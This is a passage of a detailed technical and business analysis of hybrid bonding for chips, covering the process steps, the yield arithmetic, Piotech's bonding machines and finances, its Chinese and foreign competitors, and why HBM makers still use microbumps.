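# Piotech's hybrid bonding equipment and China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory

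## How hybrid bonding joins chips and wafers

Piotech (拓荆科技), a company in Shenyang, in north-east China, makes equipment for chip factories and trades on the Shanghai stock exchange under the code 688072. According to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), most of its 6.52 billion yuan of revenue in 2025 came from machines that deposit thin films on wafers, and 136 million yuan, about 2%, came from hybrid bonding machines.

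Hybrid bonding joins two polished surfaces without solder, bonding insulator to insulator and copper to copper. It is relevant to two kinds of memory, 3D NAND and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 3D NAND is flash storage, used in phones and solid-state drives, and manufacturers build its memory cells in many layers on one wafer. HBM consists of DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, which loses its contents without power. An HBM maker cuts DRAM wafers into dies (single chips), stacks the dies on a base die, and sells the stack to go beside an AI processor. Unlike the layers in 3D NAND, the layers of an HBM stack start out as separate chips that must be joined.

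AI processors need this memory because they have to read a lot of data to run a language model. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory systems for such models, explains that they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that for each token the processor has to read the model's weights and a store of data about the conversation so far. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives, limits how fast it can generate text. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, holds up to 64 gibibytes in as many as 16 dies and delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). At that rate, reading a full stack takes about a thirtieth of a second, so a model that had to read all of it for every token could generate only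 about 30 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the processor. Serving many users together lets the processor generate more tokens each time it reads the weights, but every added user also takes up memory.

Ma and Patterson note that the peak 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### From solder bumps to copper pads

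HBM gets its bandwidth from a wide interface, which has 2,048 data pins in an HBM4 stack. Signals and power travel through the stack along through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections that pass through a die. To make them, a manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and a barrier that keeps copper out of the silicon, fills them with copper, and later thins the wafer from the back to expose the copper. *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* (Patel, Xie and Koch, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the etching as slow and TSVs as a bottleneck in HBM production at the time.

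A TSV carries a signal through one die. In most HBM made today, microbumps, which are tiny metal bumps capped with solder, carry it to the next. Thermocompression bonding uses heat and pressure to join the dies through these bumps. The Korean memory maker SK hynix has developed an alternative that melts the bumps between the stacked chips and fills the remaining gaps with a liquid moulding compound.

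Solder bumps must be spaced apart because a bump that collapses spreads sideways towards its neighbours. This spacing is usually measured as pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives a historical microbump pitch of about 40 microns, shrinking towards 10 in the latest memory. It gives a pitch of 6 microns for the most advanced hybrid bonding in production.

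The density of connections rises steeply as the pitch shrinks. On a square grid, the number of connections per square millimetre is (1,000 ÷ pitch in microns)². That gives 625 at a pitch of 40 microns, 10,000 at 10 microns and about 27,800 at 6 microns. Figures from the chipmaker TSMC, cited by Tom's Hardware, work out to only about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for hybrid bonding, possibly because some pads supply power and others are dummies.

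Direct copper joints also have lower resistance than solder, which saves energy on every bit moved. But hybrid bonding is less tolerant of dust because it leaves no gap between the two surfaces. Bumped dies have a gap between them, which is filled later, and a speck of dust there may do no harm.

### The process, step by step

The bonding layer is built on top of a finished wafer, above the transistors and their wiring. A machine first deposits an insulator, usually silicon oxide or silicon carbonitride, by plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react in a plasma and leave a solid film. Lithography and etching then open holes in the film, and plating fills them with copper. Piotech's main product is this type of deposition equipment, so it can supply machines for depositing the insulator as well as for bonding.

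The proportion of copper on the surface affects the bond. *GEMINI FB BONDSCALE*, a brochure from the Austrian bonding-machine maker EV Group, reprints results from tests by imec, a Belgian research centre, at a pitch of 300 nanometres. When copper covered 20% of the surface, the bond had no voids (unbonded gaps). At 25%, with pads of equal size on both wafers, a void opened along the interface and the share of working connections fell sharply.

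**Polishing.** The manufacturer polishes the wafer with a chemically active slurry until the insulator is smooth to within about half a nanometre and the copper to within about one. The polish must also leave the copper slightly lower than the insulator, so that the insulators meet first. Burggraf (2021), in *Bonding Technologies for the Next Generation Integration Schemes*, a presentation for EV Group, specifies a dip of 2 to 4 nanometres; Patel and colleagues give about 5. If the copper is too low, it doesn't touch the copper opposite and leaves an open circuit, while copper that is too high pushes the insulators apart, and the bond may peel or crack. There are exceptions at the finest pitches, such as 1 micron, where Sony got better results with copper that stood slightly above the insulator.

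The number of pads makes this control hard. *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025), a mathematical model of bonding yield, gives a range of hundreds of thousands to several million pads per die. If a die has a million pads, all of them must work, and they fail independently, a failure rate of one pad in ten million spoils nearly one die in ten.

In plasma activation, a nitrogen plasma makes both surfaces attract water, which lets them bond weakly at room temperature. The treatment also lowers the temperature needed for the final heating. The activated surfaces pick up contamination easily, and Burggraf advises bringing the wafers together immediately after preparing them.

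**Cleaning.** Purified water, agitated by high-frequency sound, removes particles without scratching the polished surface, which scrubbing can damage. Estimates of the void caused by one particle vary widely. Patel and colleagues write that a particle 1 micron high leaves a void 10 millimetres across, while Chen and Gupta, who fitted their model to measured voids, put the diameter at hundreds of microns. Even a void 300 microns across covers roughly 2,000 pads at a 6-micron pitch. A spare pad helps only if it lies outside the void, so a designer cannot simply put it next to the pad it backs up.

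Hybrid bonding therefore takes place in cleanrooms more like a chip factory's than a traditional packaging plant's. In Chen and Gupta's model, cutting particle density from 0.1 to 0.01 per square centimetre reduces losses from particles to about 1%.

**Alignment.** In EV Group's machines, one camera above the wafers and one below locate marks on the two facing surfaces, and the machine calculates how far to move each wafer. The error that remains after bonding is called the overlay. Part of it is a shift or rotation, and part comes from warped wafers, which stretch unevenly as they flatten against each other. A stretch of one part in a million puts the pads at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer 150 nanometres out of line with the pads they should join.

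How much error a bond can tolerate depends on the size of the pads. Chen and Gupta recommend keeping the total error within half the diameter of the lower pad. If pads are half as wide as the pitch, a 6-micron pitch allows an error of 1.5 microns, and a 200-nanometre pitch allows only 50 nanometres. Beyond the limit, the contact area shrinks and its resistance rises. The insulation between a pad and the one next to its intended match also gets thinner and may break down.

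At room temperature, the wafers first touch at the centre, and the bond then spreads outwards as a wave. A particle in its path leaves a main void and, behind it, a tail of smaller ones that can run for several millimetres towards the edge. Burggraf describes contact in ordinary cleanroom air, whereas Patel and colleagues describe a vacuum chamber and about 20 minutes of light pressure, probably because the machines differ. At this stage the bond is weak and joins only the insulators.

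An oven then heats the pair to between 200 and 400°C, which makes the bonds between the insulators strong and permanent. Copper expands more than the insulator around it, so the pads rise, close the gap left by polishing, and press together. At ordinary expansion rates, copper one micron deep grows by about 5 nanometres when it warms by 300 degrees, which is why polishing must be accurate to a few nanometres. Copper crystals then grow across the boundary and join the two pads into one piece of metal.

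Fusion bonding is simpler than hybrid bonding. It joins two flat wafers through their insulating surfaces only and makes no electrical connection. It uses activation, contact and heating in the same order, but there is no copper to level or line up.

Sound waves reveal voids in the bond, and infrared light, which passes through silicon, can measure the overlay. Piotech sells an infrared instrument for this purpose. It helps to check the overlay before the heating, when a machine can still pull a badly aligned pair apart and try again.

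### Whole wafers or single dies

Manufacturers can use hybrid bonding in two ways. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, they join two whole wafers and then cut them into dies. In die-to-wafer bonding, they cut one wafer into dies first and place those dies one at a time onto the other wafer.

Bonding whole wafers together allows a finer pitch than bonding individual dies to a wafer. In May 2026 imec (2026) and EV Group reported wafer-to-wafer bonding at a pitch of 200 nanometres, with an overlay error below 40 nanometres on every die of a 300-millimetre wafer. That is within the 50-nanometre allowance calculated above. The same week CEA-Leti (2026), a French research institute, reported die-to-wafer bonding at a pitch of 1 micron, which it believes to be a first. Its test structures had up to 100,000 links and gave the expected yields at pitches from 5 down to 2 microns, but at 1 micron the accuracy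 of existing machines limited the yield. The wafer-to-wafer pitch is five times finer, which allows 25 times as many links in the same area. Both are laboratory results, well ahead of the 6-micron pitch used in production.

Bonding whole wafers is also faster, because one alignment serves every die. If a wafer holds 500 dies, adding eleven layers takes eleven wafer bonds, compared with 5,500 placements if the dies are bonded individually. For each placement, the machine must pick up a die, flip it, align it and set it down, and the more time it spends on accuracy, the fewer dies it places in an hour. Researchers are trying to ease this trade-off by letting dies align themselves. CEA-Leti's *Next generation hybrid bonding* cites thousands of dies an hour at an accuracy of 200 nanometres for that approach.

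Particles are another problem. Cutting a wafer into dies produces them, and so does the moving arm that handles the dies. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, however, the cutting happens after the surfaces have sealed. Some manufacturers avoid the problem by placing cut dies on a carrier wafer, cleaning them all together, and bonding the carrier as if it were an ordinary wafer. This requires a second alignment, whose error adds to that of the first.

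Die-to-wafer bonding has advantages that make up for these handicaps. It can join dies that differ in size and come from different production processes, whereas wafer-to-wafer bonding requires dies of identical size. More important for memory stacks, the manufacturer can test the dies before bonding and discard the bad ones. However, the test probes scratch the copper pads, so the wafer may need another polish.

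### What testing does for yield

The choice between bonding whole wafers and bonding single dies depends largely on die size. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so a wafer of large dies has a lower share of good ones, and wafer-to-wafer bonding wastes more good dies by joining them to defective ones. Patel and colleagues find that bonding whole wafers is cheaper for small dies and bonding single dies is cheaper for large ones. The number of layers matters just as much, as a calculation shows using round, illustrative numbers that don't come from a manufacturer.

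If 95% of the dies on one wafer and 98% of those on another are good, and their defects fall independently, perfect bonding would produce about 93% good pairs (0.95 × 0.98). That is two percentage points lower than the weaker wafer's yield, a loss a manufacturer may accept in return for speed and accuracy.

If twelve layers are stacked without testing and 95% of the dies in each layer are good, 0.95¹², or 54%, of the stacks will be good, because one bad die ruins a stack. If all twelve dies are tested first and known to be good, only the joints can fail. There are twelve joints, including the one to the base die, so if each succeeds 99% of the time, 0.99¹², or 89%, of the stacks will be good.

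The comparison so far favors the untested stack by assuming that all its joints are perfect. If 99% of its joints succeed, as in the tested stack, its yield drops to 48%. But the advantage of testing depends on how well the single dies bond. If dirt or misalignment lowered the success rate to 95% per joint, a stack of twelve tested dies would yield 54%, the same as the untested stack with perfect joints. And if 99% of the dies on DRAM wafers were good, stacking them untested with perfect joints would yield 89%.

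## Piotech's bonding machines and their customers

Piotech makes machines for both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer bonding. Chipmakers use the wafer-to-wafer bonders in production and have ordered more of them. The die-to-wafer bonder, which an HBM maker could use to stack tested dies, was still in trials at the end of 2025.

Piotech's bonding work began in 2018. The company writes in its annual report that it added machines for stacking chips to its thin-film business because it expected chipmaking to move beyond shrinking transistors. A subsidiary, Piotech Jianke (拓荆键科), in Haining in the eastern province of Zhejiang, now seems to do most of the bonding work. Its revenue in 2025 was 138 million yuan, almost the same as the 136 million yuan that the whole group earned from hybrid bonding machines.

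In 2025 Piotech Jianke arranged a funding round of 1.04 billion yuan, more than seven times its revenue that year. Piotech's share was 450 million, partly in debt claims rather than cash, leaving about 590 million for other investors. After the round Piotech still controls the subsidiary, with about 77% of the votes, but it owns only 53.6%, so nearly half of any future profit will belong to other shareholders.

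### From trial to sale

Piotech books a sale only after the customer has accepted the machine. Some customers ask to try a new model before buying it, so Piotech installs a demonstration machine on their production line. If the machine passes the customer's tests, the trial becomes a sale. This process, called customer validation, can take a long time. For a deposition machine, the customer may wait until the chips are finished and packaged, then test their reliability and lifespan.

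At the end of 2025, Piotech had 391 machines of all kinds in its inventory, most of them already shipped to customers. It sold 250 that year. A machine can therefore stand in a customer's factory for many months before it adds anything to revenue, and a shipment is weak evidence that the customer will keep it. Validation is better evidence, and a repeat order is better still, because by then the customer knows how the machine runs.

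### The machines

The table lists Piotech's bonding machines and the instruments that go with them, as Piotech described them at the end of 2025.

| Machine | Function | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dione 300 | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding | In volume use, with repeat orders |
| Dione 300 eX | Faster, more accurate successor to Dione 300 | In customer validation |
| Dione 300F eX | Wafer-to-wafer fusion bonding | First machine passed validation |
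| Propus 300 | Prepares wafers and cut dies for die-to-wafer bonding | On sale, with repeat orders |
| Pleione 300 | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | In customer validation |
| Crux 300 | Measures overlay after bonding | Passed validation |
| Ascella 300 | Measures the strength of a wafer-to-wafer bond | Passed validation |
| Lyra 300 | Separates bonded wafers with a laser | Newly developed |

Chipmakers can use Bianca, one of Piotech's deposition machines, before bonding to correct warped wafers, which are hard to align. The machine adds a film to the back of the wafer to counter the warping. Piotech had shipped more than 80 Bianca reaction chambers by the end of 2025, but chipmakers also use them in ordinary production, so the total is a poor measure of bonding activity.

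The Dione 300 was Piotech's first hybrid bonding machine. It bonds 300-millimetre wafers at room temperature, and its customers include makers of advanced memory and logic chips. Piotech also markets it for image sensors. Several Dione 300s passed validation in 2025, some at new customers.

The fusion bonder, Dione 300F eX, attaches a wafer with circuits on it to a blank carrier wafer. The first customer to accept one makes advanced logic chips, not memory.

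Die-to-wafer bonding needs two machines. Propus activates and cleans the wafer and the cut dies, and Pleione picks the dies one at a time and bonds them to the wafer. Piotech names HBM as a main use for both. Customers were reordering Propus while Pleione was still on trial, most likely because they were using Propus with another company's die bonder or on development lines. Repeat orders for Propus suggest that Chinese customers are working on die-to-wafer bonding, but not that they have chosen Pleione for the bonding itself.

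Piotech added that it was still improving Pleione's performance for volume production while the trial went on. That suggests the machine could already bond dies but was not yet fast or consistent enough for a factory.

The two inspection instruments are easier to sell separately. Crux, the infrared instrument for measuring overlay, works on both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer bonds, so a factory with foreign bonding machines could also use it. Ascella works only on bonded wafers.

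Lyra is for wafers that need only temporary support. To work on the back of a very thin wafer, manufacturers usually glue it to a carrier, but the glue leaves residue and tolerates heat poorly. Lyra uses a permanent bond instead, with a sacrificial layer between the wafer and the carrier. A laser later shines through the silicon carrier, and the sacrificial layer absorbs the energy and turns to plasma, releasing the carrier. Piotech suggests using Lyra for DRAM with a vertical structure and for advanced logic.

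### Alignment and accuracy

For hybrid bonding, Piotech describes optics on one side of the wafers, rather than above and below them as in EV Group's machines. The machine then moves its alignment equipment less often, which saves time and reduces the error added by movement. Piotech does not explain how the optics detect the alignment marks on both wafers, but they could use infrared light.

To align a carrier wafer with a circuit wafer, a camera finds each wafer's edge and the small notch cut into it, so the manufacturer doesn't have to print alignment marks. This method is accurate only to about a micron, which is too coarse for fine copper pads but enough when one of the wafers is blank.

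Piotech gives the accuracy of Dione 300 and Pleione as "hundred-nanometre class" (百纳米级), which could mean 100 nanometres or several hundred. Under Chen and Gupta's rule, again assuming pads half as wide as the pitch, an error of 100 nanometres would allow pitches down to 0.4 microns, and an error of 500 nanometres would allow pitches down to 2 microns. Either accuracy would be good enough for the 6-micron pitch now in production.

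The ambiguity would start to matter for a logic chip design from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Huawei wants to speed up its processors by splitting their circuits between two layers of silicon, so that signals travel a shorter distance. 朱 (2026), in the National Business Daily article *半导体设备巨头拓荆科技完成46亿元定增，资金投向未提及混合键合设备*, gives the requirements for this stacking as a pitch of 1.5 microns and an overlay below 500 nanometres. Chen and Gupta's rule is stricter and would allow only 375 nanometres. A machine accurate to 100 nanometres meets both limits, while one accurate to 450 nanometres meets only the limit 朱 reports.

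Piotech also claims that Dione 300 matches the accuracy, throughput and uptime of foreign machines already in volume production, and that Dione 300 eX matches the most advanced foreign models. Outsiders cannot check either claim because Piotech's product descriptions do not give overlay in nanometres or the number of wafers processed per hour. To compare Dione with the result from imec and EV Group, which held for every die on the wafer, they would also need to know whether Piotech's overlay figure was an average or a limit met by every die.

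Customers have bought the Dione 300 more than once, so it must be accurate enough for the products they make with it, though those products may have a fairly wide pitch.

Speed is a bigger unknown for Pleione. Piotech describes the machine's throughput as high but gives no number. One machine would take five and a half hours to make the 5,500 placements in the earlier stacking example at 1,000 dies an hour, and more than a day at 200 an hour.

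### Sales, research and customers

Piotech's hybrid bonding revenue grew by 42% in 2025, from about 96 million yuan the year before. Total revenue grew by 59%, so bonding's share fell from 2.3% to 2.1%. Plasma-enhanced deposition machines brought in 5.14 billion yuan, nearly 80% of the total.

Piotech does not report how many bonding machines it sold. Its products sold for an average of about 25 million yuan each in 2025, and at that price 136 million yuan would buy five or six machines. Bonding machines may cost much more or less than the average, but the number sold was probably small. "Volume use" here means that factories make products with the machines, not that Piotech ships them in large numbers.

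Piotech Jianke lost 37.5 million yuan in 2025, equal to 27% of its revenue. The whole group made a profit of 927 million yuan, so it can easily cover the loss.

Piotech spent 84 million yuan during the year on developing bonding machines and their instruments. That was 10% of the spending on its main research projects, while the product line brought in 2% of revenue. By the end of the year, Piotech had spent 204 million of the 206 million yuan planned for the whole programme. Two bonders are still in validation and Lyra has only just left development, so the company will almost certainly need to spend more than it planned.

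Piotech says in its risk disclosures that bonding equipment is still at an early stage of industrial use. It says some applications have not been proven at scale, and customers may ask for more customised machines, which would raise research costs and lengthen validation. It names HBM and 3D NAND among the fields the technology serves, but does not break down its bonding sales between them.

Piotech depends heavily on a few customers. Five of them accounted for 79% of its sales in 2025, and one accounted for 53%, or 3.45 billion yuan. Piotech doesn't name this customer, but attributes the sales to the customer's factory expansion and to large batches of machines passing validation there during the year. The purchases must have been overwhelmingly deposition equipment, because bonding machines would have made up only 4% of the customer's spending even if it had bought every one Piotech sold.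 The size of its purchases therefore can't be used to identify who buys the bonding machines. But if this customer stopped expanding, Piotech would have less money to develop them.

### Changes during 2026

*拓荆科技Q3盈利翻倍突破 新品放量打开三维集成新空间* (2026), a digest of brokers' research from the Chinese financial website 中财网, reports that Dione 300 eX had passed customer validation by November 2026. The brokers forecast that the machine would be used in advanced packaging and HBM production. A digest published five days later on the same site, *拓荆科技先进制程量产突破 毛利率跃升驱动盈利爆发* (2026), repeats the validation and lists hybrid bonding among the products that Piotech ships at scale to memory and logic customers. Neither digest mentions the die bonder, Pleione, so it is unclear from them whether it has passed its trial.

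Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, had made a stronger claim at a conference in Shanghai in September. According to 财联社's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026), he said that products related to hybrid bonding were already in large-scale volume production and that Piotech was setting up a centre for 3D chip equipment. His claim about production is hard to reconcile with the company's own description from a few months before, "an early stage of industrial use", though sales may have picked up in the meantime. "Related products" could also cover Dione 300, Propus and the inspection instruments, so the claim doesn't show that chipmakers are using Pleione in production.

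Piotech's revenue rose by 49% to 2.91 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the company's half-year summary (拓荆科技, 2026). In the third quarter it rose by less than 2%. *公允价值变动收益16.37亿元，拓荆科技前三季度归母净利24.31亿元，同比增336.79%* (陈, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that revenue depended on which types of machine customers happened to accept in the quarter. Customer validation can therefore shift a whole quarter's results, so one flat quarter is weak evidence of falling demand.

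Profit for the first nine months more than quadrupled to 2.43 billion yuan, but much of that came from a 1.64 billion yuan rise in the value of Piotech's investments. Excluding one-off items, profit roughly doubled to 929 million yuan. Gross margin also improved, from 33% to 42%. Piotech credited this to a list of advanced deposition products that, as 陈 quotes it, includes no bonding machine. The second broker digest does include hybrid bonding among the causes of growth, but the company's explanation is more reliable, and it suggests that bonding was still too small to affect the results noticeably.

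In June 2026 Piotech raised 4.6 billion yuan by selling new shares. It assigned 1.5 billion to a factory in Shenyang that will make deposition equipment, 2 billion to a research centre that will develop deposition processes, including some for stacked chips, and 1.1 billion to working capital. 朱 points out that Piotech did not mention bonding machines among the uses, although interest in bonding had helped to push up its share price. Piotech may still be interested in bonding, since Piotech Jianke had arranged its own funding the year before, but the plan shows that the parent company expects most of its growth to come from deposition.

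### Foreign and Chinese competitors

Piotech writes that EV Group and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, hold the great majority of the world market for wafer-level bonding machines. Piotech has won repeat orders in China against that competition, and all its 2025 revenue came from the mainland. It already supplies deposition machines to about 100 production lines, which helps it find buyers for its bonders. A Chinese bonder also offers customers some protection against export controls, although Piotech still buys some of its parts abroad.

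Other companies lead in die bonding. *混合键合设备* (刘 and 李, 2026), a study for the brokerage Dongxing Securities, presents the Dutch company Besi as the front-runner. The Dutch lithography machine maker ASML is also pursuing hybrid bonding, according to *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

Piotech also has a Chinese rival in die bonding and may be behind it. In March 2026 Naura, one of China's largest makers of chip equipment, showed a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder called Qomola HPD30 at a trade fair in Shanghai. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) cites a Chinese press report that Naura was among the first in the country to complete process verification of such a machine at a customer. Three months earlier, Piotech's Pleione had not passed validation.

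The two milestones may not be equivalent. Process verification shows that a machine can carry out the bonding step on a customer's site, while Piotech's validation ends with the customer accepting the machine and Piotech booking the sale. The report on Naura does not mention repeat orders, accuracy or speed. On this evidence, Piotech is the more established supplier of wafer bonders, but it has no clear lead in the die bonders that could stack HBM.

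More competition is coming. Hsiao reported in October 2026 that China's largest equipment makers were entering hybrid bonding through acquisitions. Analysts told DIGITIMES that US export controls had cut these companies' customers off from the tools for making the smallest transistors, and that denser stacking was one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap. Huawei calls its version of this approach the Tau scaling law.

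Shareholdings complicate the rivalry. AMEC, another leading Chinese toolmaker, owns 6.3% of Piotech, and AMEC's chairman sits on Piotech's board. In 2025 Piotech bought a stake in Ningbo Xinfeng Precision (芯丰精密) as part of a plan to extend its business in chip stacking and other fields. Buying a company can save years of development, but customers still have to validate each machine on their production lines.

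## Why flash memory uses hybrid bonding before HBM does

Flash makers adopted hybrid bonding first because a flash chip needs only one bond between two wafers, which is easier than making the dozen or more bonds between tested dies in an HBM stack. The bond also improves flash immediately, whereas HBM makers can still use microbumps, which cost less.

### Two wafers for one flash chip

A 3D NAND chip contains memory cells and the control circuits that select, read and write them. Manufacturers traditionally built both on one wafer, with the circuits beside the cells or underneath them. Building many layers of cells takes long periods of high heat, which degrades fast transistors on the same wafer. Circuits beside the cells also take up area that could hold data.

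Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a flash maker in Wuhan, announced a different design in August 2018. It puts the cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another (Shilov 2018, *Yangtze Memory Unveils Xtacking Architecture for 3D NAND*). 3D InCites' *Xperi Licenses Hybrid Bonding Technology to YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies Co)* describes the manufacturing steps for a later version. YMTC builds the transistors and four layers of metal wiring on one wafer, and the cells and three layers of wiring on the other. It turns the cell wafer upside down and bonds the two face to face, so their top wiring layers meet. Then it thins the cell wafer from the back, makes vertical connections through it and adds a last layer of metal.

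YMTC's *About Xtacking®* gives the number of connections as "millions" in one place and "billions" in another. Millions is far more likely, because a billion connections on a 60-square-millimetre die, the size of YMTC's 128-layer chip, would need a pitch of about 245 nanometres, close to imec's laboratory record.

With two wafers, YMTC can choose a separate process for each and, as Yole Group notes, make both at the same time. Faster transistors also speed up data transfer into and out of the chip. In 2018 YMTC said Xtacking could reach 3 gigabits a second per pin, when most of the industry offered 1 gigabit or less.

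The saving in area is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-Based Yangtze Memory Starts 64-Layer NAND Production*, YMTC said that cells filled over 90% of an Xtacking die and less than 65% of a conventional one, making its dies 25% smaller. James and Choe, of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, compared 64-layer chips from several makers. Xtacking stored 4.41 gigabits per square millimetre, nearly 30% more than Samsung's chip, but Micron and Intel reached 4.40 without bonding, by putting the circuits under the cells. Bonding therefore saved area only compared with putting the circuits beside the cells. Its lasting advantage is that each wafer can be made differently, which matters more as layers are added, because circuits built under the cells then have to withstand more heat and stress.

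YMTC built its first generation of flash memory, which had 32 layers, on a single wafer. TechInsights' *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology* reports that the second to fifth generations all use bonded wafers. The 128-layer chip stored 92% more data per square millimetre than the 64-layer one. The fifth generation uses Xtacking 4.0, and the first of these chips that TechInsights found on sale stored 12.66 gigabits per square millimetre.

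YMTC licensed hybrid bonding technology from the American company Xperi. In early 2025 the Korean press reported that Samsung had licensed YMTC's bonding patents for its own next generation of flash. SK hynix showed its first wafer-bonded flash, with 375 layers, in August 2026. StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026* (2026) reports that drives using it are due to enter mass production in the first half of 2027, more than eight years after YMTC announced Xtacking.

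### What hybrid bonding would change in an HBM stack

SK hynix and Samsung both use microbumps in current HBM. SK hynix joins them with the melting method described earlier, while Samsung puts a film of filler between the dies and uses thermocompression bonding. Hybrid bonding would use neither bumps nor filler.

The most immediate gain would be in height. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, limited HBM stacks to 720 microns through HBM3E and raised the limit to 775 microns for HBM4. Jaesik Lee, a vice president at SK hynix America, explained the new limit at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. A standard logic wafer is 775 microns thick, he said, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor beside it and get in the way of the cooling plate (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, 2026).

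The table shows how thick each DRAM die could be under different limits. It assumes a 50-micron base die and, where there are bumps, 10-micron gaps. *TSMC, HBM 패키징 당분간 '마이크로범프'…협력사에 5μm 숙제* (이, 2026) gives roughly this height for HBM4 bumps. Real stacks lose some height to other parts.

| Height limit (microns) | DRAM layers | Die thickness with microbumps (microns) | Die thickness with hybrid bonding (microns) |
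|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 16 | 32 | 42 |
| 775 | 16 | 35 | 45 |
| 775 | 20 | 26 | 36 |
| 900 | 20 | 33 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 38 | 48 |

Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* puts current die thickness at 30 to 50 microns. A 20-layer stack with microbumps would need thinner dies than that to meet the HBM4 height limit, but one with hybrid bonding could use dies within the range. Thinner dies warp more easily, and a larger share of their thickness is oxide, which conducts heat poorly.

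Heat also escapes more easily from a stack without filler. Samsung claims that hybrid bonding lowers thermal resistance by more than 20% compared with thermocompression bonding. But makers have other ways to cool a stack. SK hynix claims a reduction of over 30% from iHBM, which builds a cooling component into the stack's hottest area, and Samsung is also developing a heat-conducting block. The companies may have measured against different baselines.

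For now, the number of connections is a weaker argument for hybrid bonding in HBM. An HBM4 die has over 20,000 TSVs, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and SK hynix puts the limit of its present method at a pitch of about 18 microns. At that pitch, 20,000 connections would fit into 6.5 square millimetres, less than 5% of the die. (Semiconductor Engineering gives HBM4 a pitch of 10 microns, which is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's limit and may actually be the bump height.) HBM5 should double the width of the interface to 4,096 bits, which would still leave room. The argument will become stronger if designers keep widening the interface.

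An engineering director at the packaging company ASE told Semiconductor Engineering that hybrid bonding uses a tenth as much energy per bit as microbumps. That figure probably covers only the joint. Moving data through the DRAM, the base die and the link to the processor also takes energy, so the saving for the whole system would be much smaller.

### Why HBM4 kept microbumps

Many in the industry expected 16-layer HBM4 to need hybrid bonding. The HBM4 standard, which JEDEC published in April 2025, made hybrid bonding unnecessary by allowing an extra 55 microns of height. JEDEC was considering a further increase in 2026, although Tom's Hardware dates the 55-micron increase to January of that year. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) cites Korean reports of a limit of about 900 microns, starting with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. By July, a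 limit of 1,000 microns was under discussion for 20-layer HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). At that height, as the table shows, 20 layers with microbumps could use thicker dies than 16 layers can today. Processor makers would then have to find a way to cool a chip that sits lower than its memory.

Customers are not pushing for taller stacks either. A memory executive cited by TrendForce said that talks about 16-layer HBM remained limited and that 12 layers would stay the mainstream for HBM4E. NVIDIA was considering 8-layer stacks for its Rubin Ultra processor.

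Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reported in August that process control and cost might delay hybrid bonding in HBM beyond HBM5. Heating a finished DRAM die to 300°C can damage its ability to hold data. Dishing, the dip that polishing leaves in the copper, can vary from pad to pad. A cooler oven would protect the DRAM but make dishing harder to tolerate, because the copper would rise less. By the estimate given earlier, it would rise about 3 nanometres if warmed by 200 degrees, instead of 5 if warmed by 300.

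Hybrid bonding also costs more, since it needs new machines and cleaner rooms. A memory maker that adopts it early has to compete with stacks made on cheaper, proven equipment.

Microbumps are still improving too. TSMC, which attaches finished HBM stacks to processors, has reportedly asked suppliers to develop bumps of about 5 microns for that connection, with volume production estimated for the second half of 2028.

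As a compromise, a maker could join DRAM dies in face-to-face pairs by hybrid bonding, then stack the pairs with microbumps, which would remove about half the gaps. Because DRAM dies are the same size, a wafer-to-wafer machine could make the pairs, though it would join some good dies to bad ones.

### The plans of SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix has 12-layer HBM4 in mass production with microbumps, and by August 2026 customers were qualifying the 16-layer version. Lee said he did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which would make HBM5 the earliest generation to use it. In September another SK hynix director said the company would not adopt hybrid bonding without a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years, according to Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). SK hynix has verified a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack but did not disclose its yield,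 according to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*. In March it reportedly placed its first order for a production system, worth about $15 million. One system is enough to learn the process, but far too few for a company that supplies about half the world's HBM.

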